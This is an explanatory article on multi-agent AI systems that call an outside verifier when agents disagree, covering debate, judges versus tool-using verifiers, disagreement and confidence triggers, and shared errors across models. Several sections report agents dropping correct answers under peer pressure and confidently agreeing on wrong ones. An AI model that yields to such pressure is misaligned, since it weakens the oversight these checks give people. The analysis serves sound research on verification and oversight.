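# Tool-augmented verification triggered by disagreement among AI agents: when external checks resolve deadlocks and when they do not

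## How a disagreement-triggered check works

A disagreement-triggered check is a method for catching errors in AI systems' answers. Several AI agents work on the same question without seeing one another's answers. If the answers match, the system returns the shared answer. If they differ, another agent gathers evidence with an outside tool, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or the original documents, and uses it to decide between them. Outside checks take time and money, so the method runs them only when the agents disagree. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which errors the method removes and which it leaves in place.

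### Agents, judges and verifiers

In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses a step, software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model gives an answer. A tool is software that the model can call during the loop. For example, a code interpreter runs a program the model has written and returns the output, which can contradict what the model predicted because it comes from executing the program.

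In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. The idea has two roots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents argue before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) used debate to raise accuracy. Copies of one chat model revised their answers over several rounds and usually converged, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. On grade-school mathematics, three agents reached 85%, against 77% for a single agent and 81% for a majority vote without debate, with error margins of about four points each.

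Debate of this kind adds no outside information, because the agents have only the question, their training and each other's text. If they still disagree when the allotted rounds end, they are deadlocked. The literature describes two roles for breaking a deadlock, which are easy to confuse. A judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. A verifier tests the claims, and in the designs discussed here it does so by gathering evidence with tools. If two agents report different totals for an invoice, a judge compares their calculations and decides which seems sounder, while a verifier opens the invoice and recomputes the total.

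The names used in published systems do not always reflect this distinction. *When Debate Helps* (2026) describes a tie-break judge instructed to "verify which answer is best supported", but it receives only the candidate responses, so it remains a judge. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026) states that its adjudicator uses no external execution or verification tools, and acknowledges that careful comparison of arguments therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) splits the two tasks between separate agents in a system that writes documents. One agent compares each draft with the sources, while the other assesses the argument and is blocked by the software from opening the sources. The agent with source access classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, which would be hard to determine from the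 drafts alone.

Debate designs have used judges far more often than verifiers. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) examined 151 designs from 141 studies and found a judge in 38.4% of them and a verifier in 6.0%. Only 6.0% of the designs let the agents consult outside material such as documents or databases. The survey's search ended in July 2025, so it misses most of the tool-based designs that have appeared since.

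### From separate answers to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company asks two agents for the total of a four-line invoice, and Agent B misreads the price of a chair as €122.00.

| Invoice line | Agent A | Agent B | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 lamps at €23.50 | €329.00 | €329.00 | €329.00 |
| 6 shelves at €48.75 | €292.50 | €292.50 | €292.50 |
| 3 chairs at €112.00 | €336.00 | €366.00 | €336.00 |
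| Delivery | €45.00 | €45.00 | €45.00 |
| Total | €1,002.50 | €1,032.50 | €1,002.50 |

The agents first answer separately. If agent A could read agent B's total before giving its own, A might copy it, removing the difference that should trigger the check.

The system then compares the answers, which it must first put into a common form so that "€1,002.50" and "1002.5 euros" count as the same. Single numbers are easy to compare, but reports and spreadsheets have to be compared claim by claim. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as any assertion about a value, an interpretation or whether a requirement is met, and counts an omission as a value of its own. A claim is a consensus claim if all agents give the same value, and a disputed claim if at least two differ.

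The trigger is the rule that determines whether the result of this comparison activates the verifier. The simplest version activates it whenever there is any difference, so totals of €1,002.50 and €1,032.50 would lead to a check.

The €30.00 difference between the two totals shows that there is an error but not where it is. Many designs therefore narrow the dispute before they call a tool. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), a model scans each agent's chain of reasoning from the start and returns the first point where they conflict. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) pairs two conflicting claims, quoted exactly, with a short question that would settle the conflict. On the invoice, the first conflict is in the third line, and the question would be how much three chairs cost. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such a point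 the crux, which can be a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion. Their agents look for it through discussion alone, and a weaker model then judges the result without outside tools.

Once the dispute has been narrowed, the system chooses a tool. A program that reads the invoice and redoes the arithmetic could help settle the dispute, because its result can match at most one agent's total. A web search for chair prices would be a poor choice, because either total could still be the right reading of this invoice whatever the search returned. Zhang and colleagues' general rule is to prefer the check that should most reduce the uncertainty about which value is correct. Their verifier estimates this by judgement rather than calculation. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering questions about images, instructs a model to state the disagreement and justify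 each tool it calls. When agents disagreed about the colour and markings of some aeroplanes, for example, the model called a tool that reports the attributes of objects. *ORBITER* (2026), which plans delivery routes, ties every tool call to one unresolved comparison between two candidates and limits how much evidence it gathers.

The verifier then writes a few lines of code that read the quantities and prices from the invoice file and compute the total, and the interpreter prints 1002.50. The source of the numbers matters as much as the arithmetic. If the verifier had copied the price of a chair from agent B's answer, the interpreter would have printed exactly agent B's total, which would have seemed to confirm it.

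The verifier rejects every candidate answer that the evidence contradicts, which here leaves agent A's total. Unlike a vote or a choice between two essays, this procedure can reject every answer. If the program had printed 1012.50, both agents would have been wrong, and the system could have returned the new figure. *Beyond Answer Voting* withholds the agents' final answers and the vote count from the verifier to keep it from leaning towards the popular answer. The verifier works out the disputed fact independently, then compares the two claims with it. Other designs give the verifier less authority. In *DART*, the agents receive the tool results and discuss the question once more before another model picks the final answer.

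A disagreement can also expose a flawed question. *MathDuels* (2026) describes a contest in which language models write mathematics problems for one another, each with a reference answer. When a solver's answer differs from the reference, a verifier checks whether the problem has a unique, well-defined solution. Problems that fail this check don't count toward the scores. For the rest, the verifier selects the correct answer, which may replace the reference answer.

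Some checks don't resolve the disagreement. Suppose both agents had read every price correctly but differed over whether "the total for the furniture" includes delivery, so that one reported €957.50 and the other €1,002.50. The interpreter would reproduce both sums, and the agents would still disagree.

A complete design needs a rule for this case, and published systems differ. *Beyond Answer Voting* returns the majority answer when it finds no dispute that it can trace to exact quotations, which gives no result when two agents disagree. *VeriEvol* (2026), a method for building training data, keeps the original answer when the verifier's objection lacks support and discards the whole item when neither side is reliable, which is not an option for someone who needs to pay an invoice. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues describe leaves the claim open in its record and, where the format allows,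 presents both readings to the user. This is the most useful of the three results for the furniture order, because the person who asked knows what "total" was supposed to mean.

### Similar designs

Three other arrangements share parts with this one.

In selective debate, disagreement or low confidence triggers more discussion but no outside check. *MediHive* (2026), a system for medical questions, opens a debate only when agreement among its agents falls below a threshold such as 0.8. This avoids needless debate, but agents that don't consult an outside source can still agree on a wrong answer.

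Other systems use tools from the first round and call on a judge only if the agents deadlock. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives one debater a search over stored Wikipedia articles and the other a live web search. If the two have not reached a well-grounded agreement by the last round, a judge rules on the accumulated record. The agents therefore gather evidence in every case, including those in which they would have agreed anyway, and a deadlock adds no new evidence.

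In the third arrangement, a verifier checks every answer, so there is no trigger. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes such a verifier with two layers. The first lists the problem's known conditions and goal, divides the proposed solution into steps, and looks for missing parts or gaps in the logic. The second solves the problem again with a suitable tool (a Python interpreter for mathematics, a symbolic solver for logic or a search engine for factual questions) and compares the result with the proposed answer. The verifier then labels the answer correct or incorrect and gives a confidence score. If the label is "incorrect", it also names the likely error and suggests a repair.

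Han and colleagues measured how often these verdicts were right, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as both solver and verifier. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, 85% of the verdicts were right, compared with 75% when a prompt simply asked the same model to check the solution. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several documents, 61% were right. Only 56% of the HotpotQA answers that the verifier passed were correct, so even checking every answer would leave many errors.

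Han and colleagues also used the verifier to decide when to stop generating answers. The system generates one answer, accepts it if it passes, and otherwise generates another, up to a limit. On MATH this gave 74.0% accuracy with an average of 1.5 answers per problem, while a majority vote over ten answers gave 73.5%. That average excludes the verifier's own work, though they also report a lower total cost. The advantage depended on the strength of the verifier. When the stronger model o3-mini solved the problems and GPT-4o checked its answers, accuracy was 88.3%, below the 91.1% from a majority vote.

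### Why wait for a disagreement

One reason to use a trigger is to save money on checks. If two agents disagree over 15 invoices in 100, the verifier runs 15 times instead of 100. But detecting disagreement requires at least two answers to every question, so the trigger saves money only if the skipped checks would have cost more than the extra answers. That is probably not true for invoice totals, because running a few lines of code costs less than having a second agent read the document. Recomputing every total would be cheaper and safer. The trigger makes more sense when a check means tracing a figure through dozens of source files or running a long simulation.

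The other reason is that a disagreement shows the verifier what to check. "Is the chair price €112.00 or €122.00?" gives it an obvious first step, which "is this report correct?" does not. Irving and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, and Bob thinks she is wrong. No judge could recount them. But Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half, and if her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob names a half he thinks is wrong, Alice divides it again, and so on. If the range contains about 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, roughly *n* such steps reduce the dispute to a single number. The judge only has to test that number and add and subtract counts.

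The procedure depends on Bob objecting. If he shared Alice's mistake, nobody would divide the range and the judge would have nothing to test. The invoice check has the same weakness. If both agents had misread the price of a chair as €122.00, both would have reported €1,032.50, the comparison would have found a match, and the interpreter would never have run. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair their disagreement check with a second investigation that looks for errors in claims that all the agents agree on.

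## What counts as disagreement and when to measure it

In the invoice example, a simple comparison showed that the two totals differed. In longer tasks, though, two agents can give the same answer for conflicting reasons, or start with different answers and agree after a discussion. Whether the verifier runs therefore depends on what the system compares and when.

### Answers, claims and reasoning steps

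Agents can disagree about the final answer, a claim behind it (such as the price of a chair) or a reasoning step. A reasoning step is an inference from claims to a conclusion, such as applying a spending rule to a total.

Suppose the company asks two agents whether the invoice needs a manager's approval, and its policy requires approval for any order above €1,000. The agents can disagree at one level while agreeing at the other two:

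| Where they disagree | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | A chair costs €112.00, so the total is €1,002.50. That is above €1,000. Yes. | A chair costs €122.00, so the total is €1,032.50. That is above €1,000. Yes. |
| Reasoning step only | The total is €1,002.50. Orders above €1,000 need approval. Yes. | The total is €1,002.50. All furniture orders need approval. Yes. |
| Final answer only | The total is €1,002.50. Orders above €1,000 need approval. Yes. | The total is €1,002.50. Orders above €1,000 need approval. No. |

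In the last row, agent B contradicts its own reasoning, perhaps by picking the wrong option at the end. A trigger that compares only final answers would catch this slip but miss the other two errors, because they don't affect the answer to this question. The misread price would matter if the company paid €1,032.50, though, and the invented furniture rule would give the wrong answer for a €200 desk.

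Comparing claims or steps catches more errors than comparing only final answers, but it also triggers the verifier on differences that don't affect what the user asked for. A sensible rule is to compare whatever the user will rely on, which is the final answer for a yes-or-no question and each claim for a report that people will quote from.

Reasoning steps are the hardest to compare, because two sound solutions can take different routes. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) converts each agent's reasoning and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and averages the distances between all pairs of agents. This is quick, but it measures how different the texts are rather than whether they conflict. Two explanations that differ only in the price of a chair would probably have almost identical embeddings.

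Comparing agents' answers is a better way to detect disagreement than asking them whether they agree. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, they ended with the option they had started with. A trigger based on reported agreement would largely have measured the tone of the instructions.

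### How much disagreement is enough

Two agents either match or differ. With a larger team, the designer also has to decide how much disagreement justifies a check.

One measure is entropy, which is zero when all the agents agree and rises as their votes spread over more answers. If a share *p<sub>a</sub>* of the agents gives answer *a*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>a</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>a</sub>*

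For ten agents that split 7 to 3, this gives

*H* = −(0.7 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.7 + 0.3 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.3) ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

With two answers, entropy is at most 1 bit, which occurs when the agents split evenly. If the three dissenters each gave a different answer, the entropy would be 1.36 bits, even though the leading answer would still have seven votes.

A vote threshold is simpler because it considers only the leading answer's share of the vote. *MediHive* sets the threshold at 0.8, so either version of the 7-to-3 split would start a debate. With five agents, the system's default, a 3-to-2 split starts a debate, but a 4-to-1 split does not, because the leading answer's share is exactly 0.8. With three agents, one dissenter is enough to start a debate. The size of the team therefore determines whether a lone dissenter, who may be the only agent with the right answer, can start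 a debate.

The experiments on *MediHive* don't show how well this threshold works. The system answered 84.3% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 80.4% for a standard debate on every question. But it also assigns specialist roles to its agents and has them revise their answers in every case, and the experiments did not include a version without the conditional debate.

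Some disagreement is due to chance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, set to minimise random variation. The copies still disagreed on 1,048 questions, or 21%. Disagreement was still a useful warning. On the disputed questions, 37% of the answers were right, compared with 75% for a single agent on the full set. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since at least one of five disagreeing agents must be wrong, but they could still have averaged up to 80%.

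### Confidence as a trigger

A system can estimate one agent's confidence instead of comparing several agents' answers. This can take less computation, because it may need only one answer. It could also flag an error that every agent would make, if that one agent had low confidence in its answer. Several systems use confidence this way, but to trigger a debate rather than an external check.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DOWN. One agent answers, and the system averages the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. If the average is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise two more agents answer, and all three revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and confidence scores.

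*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) looks for signs of hesitation instead. One agent answers a question, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. Software extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and readability, and a small neural network combines them with the confidence score to decide whether to start a debate.

SELENE needs several agents. It starts a debate if either of two signals is high: the distance between the agents' reasoning, or the gap between the confidence each agent states and the probability the model assigned to its answer. This gap measures overconfidence, so it stays low when agents are unsure and say so. If all the agents are openly unsure and reason alike, both signals are low and the system skips the debate.

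The table gives one result for each system. StrategyQA and BoolQ contain yes-or-no questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The figures for SELENE's resource use are overall multiples of what a single agent uses.

| System | Model and questions | Accuracy, always debating | Accuracy with trigger | Cost, always debating | Cost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN | GPT-4o-mini, StrategyQA | 79.0% | 80.8% | 6.0 model calls | 1.9 model calls |
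| iMAD | Gemini 2.0 Flash, MedQA | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4,034 tokens | 1,300 tokens |
| SELENE | GPT-4 Turbo, BoolQ | 83.8% | 84.9% | 3.7× | 1.9× |

The savings are large, but it is less clear that the triggers improve accuracy. SELENE also changes how the final judge works, which could explain its gain. On questions where its trigger skipped the debate, accuracy was 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than with a debate. DOWN's results vary by model. With Qwen-2.5 72B on StrategyQA, it scored 77.7%, below both a full debate (79.9%) and a single agent (78.4%).

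In another case, DOWN's gain cannot have come from debate alone. With Llama-3.3 70B on the 229 StrategyQA questions, it answered five more correctly than a single agent did. It averaged 1.07 calls per question, and a debate takes six, so only about three debates can have taken place. At least two of the extra correct answers must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the first prompt.

Other experiments suggest that confidence is a weak sign of correctness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time in the first round of debate and 60.6% in the second, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model gave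 an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 on hard arithmetic problems but got only 14.4% of them right.

Fan and colleagues also found that wrong answers often had confidence scores as high as right ones. In their comparison on MedQA, DOWN with a fixed threshold of 0.8 reached 79.2%, against 82.0% for iMAD. Eo and colleagues chose their thresholds using accuracy on labelled questions, which a new task may not have.

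A trigger designed to decide when agents should debate may also be wrong for deciding when to use a tool. On MedQA, iMAD skipped the debate on 10.5% of questions where the single agent was wrong and a debate would have been too. Fan and colleagues count these skips as good decisions because the debate would have been wasted. But an external check can provide information the agents lack, so these questions may be among those where it would help most.

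Unlike a disagreement, low confidence also doesn't show a verifier what to check. It is more useful as a supplement on questions where the agents agree.

### Before or after discussion

Discussion tends to remove disagreement whether or not it removes the error. Jiang and colleagues measured this on difficult, mostly graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They used two pairs of expert models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the experts initially disagreed and exactly one was right, 620 in total.

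The experts then had up to five turns to resolve the dispute. In each turn, an expert read the other's answer and reasoning, listed the points of conflict and judged who had the stronger case on each. It then kept its own answer or adopted the other's. The exchange stopped once they agreed, and a weaker model gave the final verdict.

An exchange could end in one of three ways, which the paper calls exit modes:

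- **Truth consensus:** both experts give the right answer.
- **Agreement trap:** both experts give the same wrong answer.
- **Disagreement collapse:** the experts still disagree after the last turn, so they are deadlocked.

For comparison, the same experts held debates in which each had to defend its first answer throughout. One question asked for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and defended it for five rounds, at times with the expression 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. The judge chose correctly, but a short program that tried every combination could have settled the question before the debate began.

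On average, the judges were right in 62.1% of cases after the collaborative exchange, 49.2% after the fixed-position debate, and 57.0% after reading each expert's arguments without an exchange between them. The collaborative method also beat debate in 11 of 12 settings after the researchers rebalanced the sample so that each expert was right about half the time. But in the original sample, always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have been right in 64.6% of cases, slightly more than the collaborative method.

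With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 619 of the 620 exchanges ran to completion, and the experts still disagreed at the end of only 12. Each pair of experts agreed in at least 96% of its cases, and the judge accepted all but two of the shared answers. Yet the accuracy figures for each set of questions imply that about 229 of the final answers were wrong. At most 12 of these followed unresolved disagreements, so about 217 or more came after the experts had agreed.

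Jiang and colleagues did not test external checks, so the following is an inference from their figures and not one of their findings. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, then

accuracy = *P*(truth consensus) + *q* × *P*(experts still disagree),

where *q* is the chance of picking the right answer in a deadlock. Replacing the judge with a verifier that has tools can raise *q*, but in this experiment the experts still disagreed in only 12 of 619 cases. A perfect verifier that ran only after the discussion would therefore have added at most 1.9 percentage points. If the first answers had activated it, it would have run in all 619 cases, each of which had one right answer to find.

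The experts' confidence would not have exposed the agreement traps either. In each turn they rated their confidence as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers then squared the difference between this number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a wrong answer gives a squared error of 0.56 at high confidence and 0.25 at medium. When the experts kept or adopted wrong answers, their average squared error ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, so they must often have been highly confident.

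### How agents abandon right answers

Agents can give up a right answer because others disagree with it. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o was especially likely to change its answer. It adopted the other expert's answer in 86% of its moves, replacing a wrong answer with the right one in 50% of moves and a right answer with a wrong one in 36%.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three smaller models on general knowledge, common-sense and arithmetic questions. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered every group's accuracy on the common-sense questions. The largest drop was on the general knowledge questions, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Across the experiments, more answers changed from right to wrong than from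 wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Instructing the agents to maximise a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem.

Models sometimes change their answers when asked to think again, so a changed answer is not always a sign of peer pressure. Hao and colleagues separated the two effects. On the disputed questions, their GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to match another agent's after the agents saw the others' choices but not their reasoning. Of these 960 changes, 295 turned a right answer wrong, 349 turned a wrong answer right, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

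The number of agents who hold the right answer also matters. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed an agent four answers attributed to its peers and varied how many were right. The agent was correct in 14% of cases when one of the four was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. A lone agent with the right answer is therefore unlikely to persuade the others. In a team of five, a 0.8 threshold is also met despite that agent's dissent if the other four agree.

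These rates depend heavily on the model. When asked to reconsider, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed exam questions, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Discussion also doesn't always lead to agreement. Positions stayed stable in Qian's experiment, though its questions had no right answer. A designer would have to measure how readily a particular team converges.

### The case for discussing first

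Discussion also settles many disputes correctly, and each dispute it settles avoids a check. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, about 390 of the 619 completed cases ended with the right answer. Fan and colleagues found that debating every MedQA question corrected 11.9% of the single agent's answers and made another 6.6% wrong. Even Wynn and colleagues found groups that improved, including one with three different models whose accuracy on general knowledge questions rose from 58% to 63%. If a check takes hours and a wrong answer does little harm, discussing first could be reasonable.

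The system cannot tell which agreements are right, and a trigger that runs after the discussion skips the check on all of them.

Some of the benefit may also come from asking the agents to think again rather than from discussion. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority vote was initially right on 76.2% of all questions. It rose to 77.4% both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading one another's reasoning corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* similarly describes debate between equals as neutral on average, which often makes a majority vote the better choice.

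A system can let agents discuss a question and still trigger verification if it records each agent's first answer and treats the question as disputed whenever those answers differ, even if the agents later agree. The agents can then use the discussion to find the exact point in dispute, which the verifier checks. DART, the image question-answering system, also calls its tools as soon as the first answers differ. If checking every dispute would take too many resources, the system could check a random sample of those that discussion appears to have settled, to estimate how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

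## Errors that all the agents share

A trigger that compares the agents' first answers catches every difference between them, including those that discussion would have hidden. But it does not call the verifier when the agents independently reach the same wrong answer. The frequency of these shared errors limits the accuracy of the whole design, however good the verifier is.

### The limit on accuracy

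On any question, the agents agree and are right, agree and are wrong, or disagree. Call the shares of questions in these groups *a*, *s* and *d*, so that *a* + *s* + *d* = 1. The system returns agreed answers unchecked and sends disputed questions to the verifier, which gets a share *v* of them right. Therefore

accuracy = *a* + *dv*.

With a perfect verifier (*v* = 1), the system's accuracy is *a* + *d*, or 1 − *s*. A better verifier cannot raise accuracy above this limit, because the verifier never runs on the questions counted in *s*.

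Suppose two agents are each right on 80% of questions, and their answers to 100 questions divide as follows:

| Outcome | Questions | Does the verifier run? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | No |
| One right, one wrong | 16 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 7 | No |

Here *d* is 21%. If the verifier is right on 70% of disputes, accuracy is 72% + 0.70 × 21% = 86.7%, compared with 80% for one agent. More than half of the remaining errors (7 of 13.3 per 100 questions) occur when both agents give the same wrong answer, so the verifier is never used. A perfect verifier would reach 93%, but only if it can return an answer that neither agent gave. If it has to pick one of the two, it also fails on the five disputed questions per 100 where both agents are wrong, and the limit falls to 88%.

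In this example, both agents are wrong on 12 questions in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 (20% × 20%). If 7 in 12 of those joint errors still matched, *s* would be 2.3% and *d* 33.7%. With the same verifier, accuracy would be 87.6%, barely better than before. With a verifier that is right on 95% of disputes, independent errors would raise accuracy from 92% to about 96%. Shared errors therefore reduce accuracy most in systems that have a good verifier.

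Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the stricter limit for any system that returns one of its models' answers, as a majority vote does. The system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so *β* was 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, while choosing a correct answer whenever any of the 67 models gave one would have scored 94.8%.

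Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a team has no right answer to choose from, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one usually picks the right letter. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the benchmark's questions, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). However, two wrong answers to an open question are less likely to match, and if they differ, the disagreement triggers a check.

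### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and Hugging Face (349 models on 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, it counts how often their answers matched on the questions that both got wrong.

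When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, close to the 7 in 12 in the example above. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Some matches beyond the random rate are to be expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause, agents that give the same wrong answer don't trigger a check, because they don't disagree.

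In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all Helm questions and 17.7% of all Hugging Face questions. These are values of *s* for a team of two, so the limits would be 90.8% and 82.3%. Both leaderboards include many weak models, and a pair of current models would make fewer mistakes that could overlap.

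However, the mistakes that better models still make are more alike. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on Helm and found that when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, the pair's wrong answers matched about 5.5 percentage points more often. If both models came from the same company, that added only 2.2 points.

Many systems use several copies of one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement between repeated runs of a model indicates a correct answer. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course each ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question, on GPQA Diamond and on competition mathematics with whole-number answers, producing 265,000 answers. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of the 50 runs 77% of the time, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.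 The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself this often 62% of the time, and 36% of its majority answers were wrong. A disagreement trigger would therefore have called the verifier less often for GPT-4.1, even though its overall accuracy was slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's.

The participants wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who ran the question. Rewording the prompt is therefore unlikely to expose most of these errors, but reordering the answer options might expose some. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for only 35%, so some of the agreement had depended on where the options appeared. A system could show each agent the options in a different order with almost no extra work, though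 this would also break up some agreement on right answers.

### Why errors coincide

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several programs from one specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs while running. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnected the system. On Swedish railways, a difference between two signalling programs turned the lights red. In both cases, disagreement triggered a safe default instead of a check by a verifier.

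The method assumes that independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with a trusted program's.

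Knight and Leveson's programs were each very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson counted these joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so comparing the outputs would have caught some of them.

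Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what the two researchers had done and said. The original paper concludes that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but it does not dismiss the method, and it notes that other applications might give different results.

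In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several vendors, which wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests were then run on a million cases. Two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting gave no protection when two of the three programs contained the same fault.

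Both experiments suggest that hard parts of a problem are one cause of shared errors. Several of the students used the angle between three points to check whether they lie on a straight line, but tested for only one of the two angles that qualify. Many of the AI agents computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. In each case the easy method is nearly right, so programmers with nothing else in common tend to choose it.

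Hard cases also explain why copies of a more accurate model are not much less likely to all be wrong together. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models read transcripts of the cooperative card game Hanabi and infer which of two conventions each player used for giving hints. Where the transcript contained evidence, GPT-5.4 mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The better model had mostly eliminated mistakes that its copies made only some of the time, leaving cases that almost every copy misread. Making Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long did not help.

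Agents can also share errors because companies often build several models on one pretrained model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a short proof of this effect, treating the pretrained model as a random draw that may be good or bad at a given question. Suppose half of all possible pretrained models lead to a 40% error rate on the question and the other half to none, so the average is 20%. Two agents built on separately drawn pretrained models are both wrong 4% of the time (20% × 20%). Two agents built on the same one are both wrong 8% of the time (half of 40% × 40%). Repeating only the later stages of training generally cannot fix a weakness that comes from the pretrained model.

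Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data as a reason but does not test that explanation. Similar fine-tuning, or some questions being harder for all three models, could produce the same pattern.

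Agents that look things up can share evidence as well as training. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), agents decided how bets on real events had turned out. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, and joint failures typically came from ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern among human forecasters. Those on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams, but those who had only received the same training shared no extra errors.

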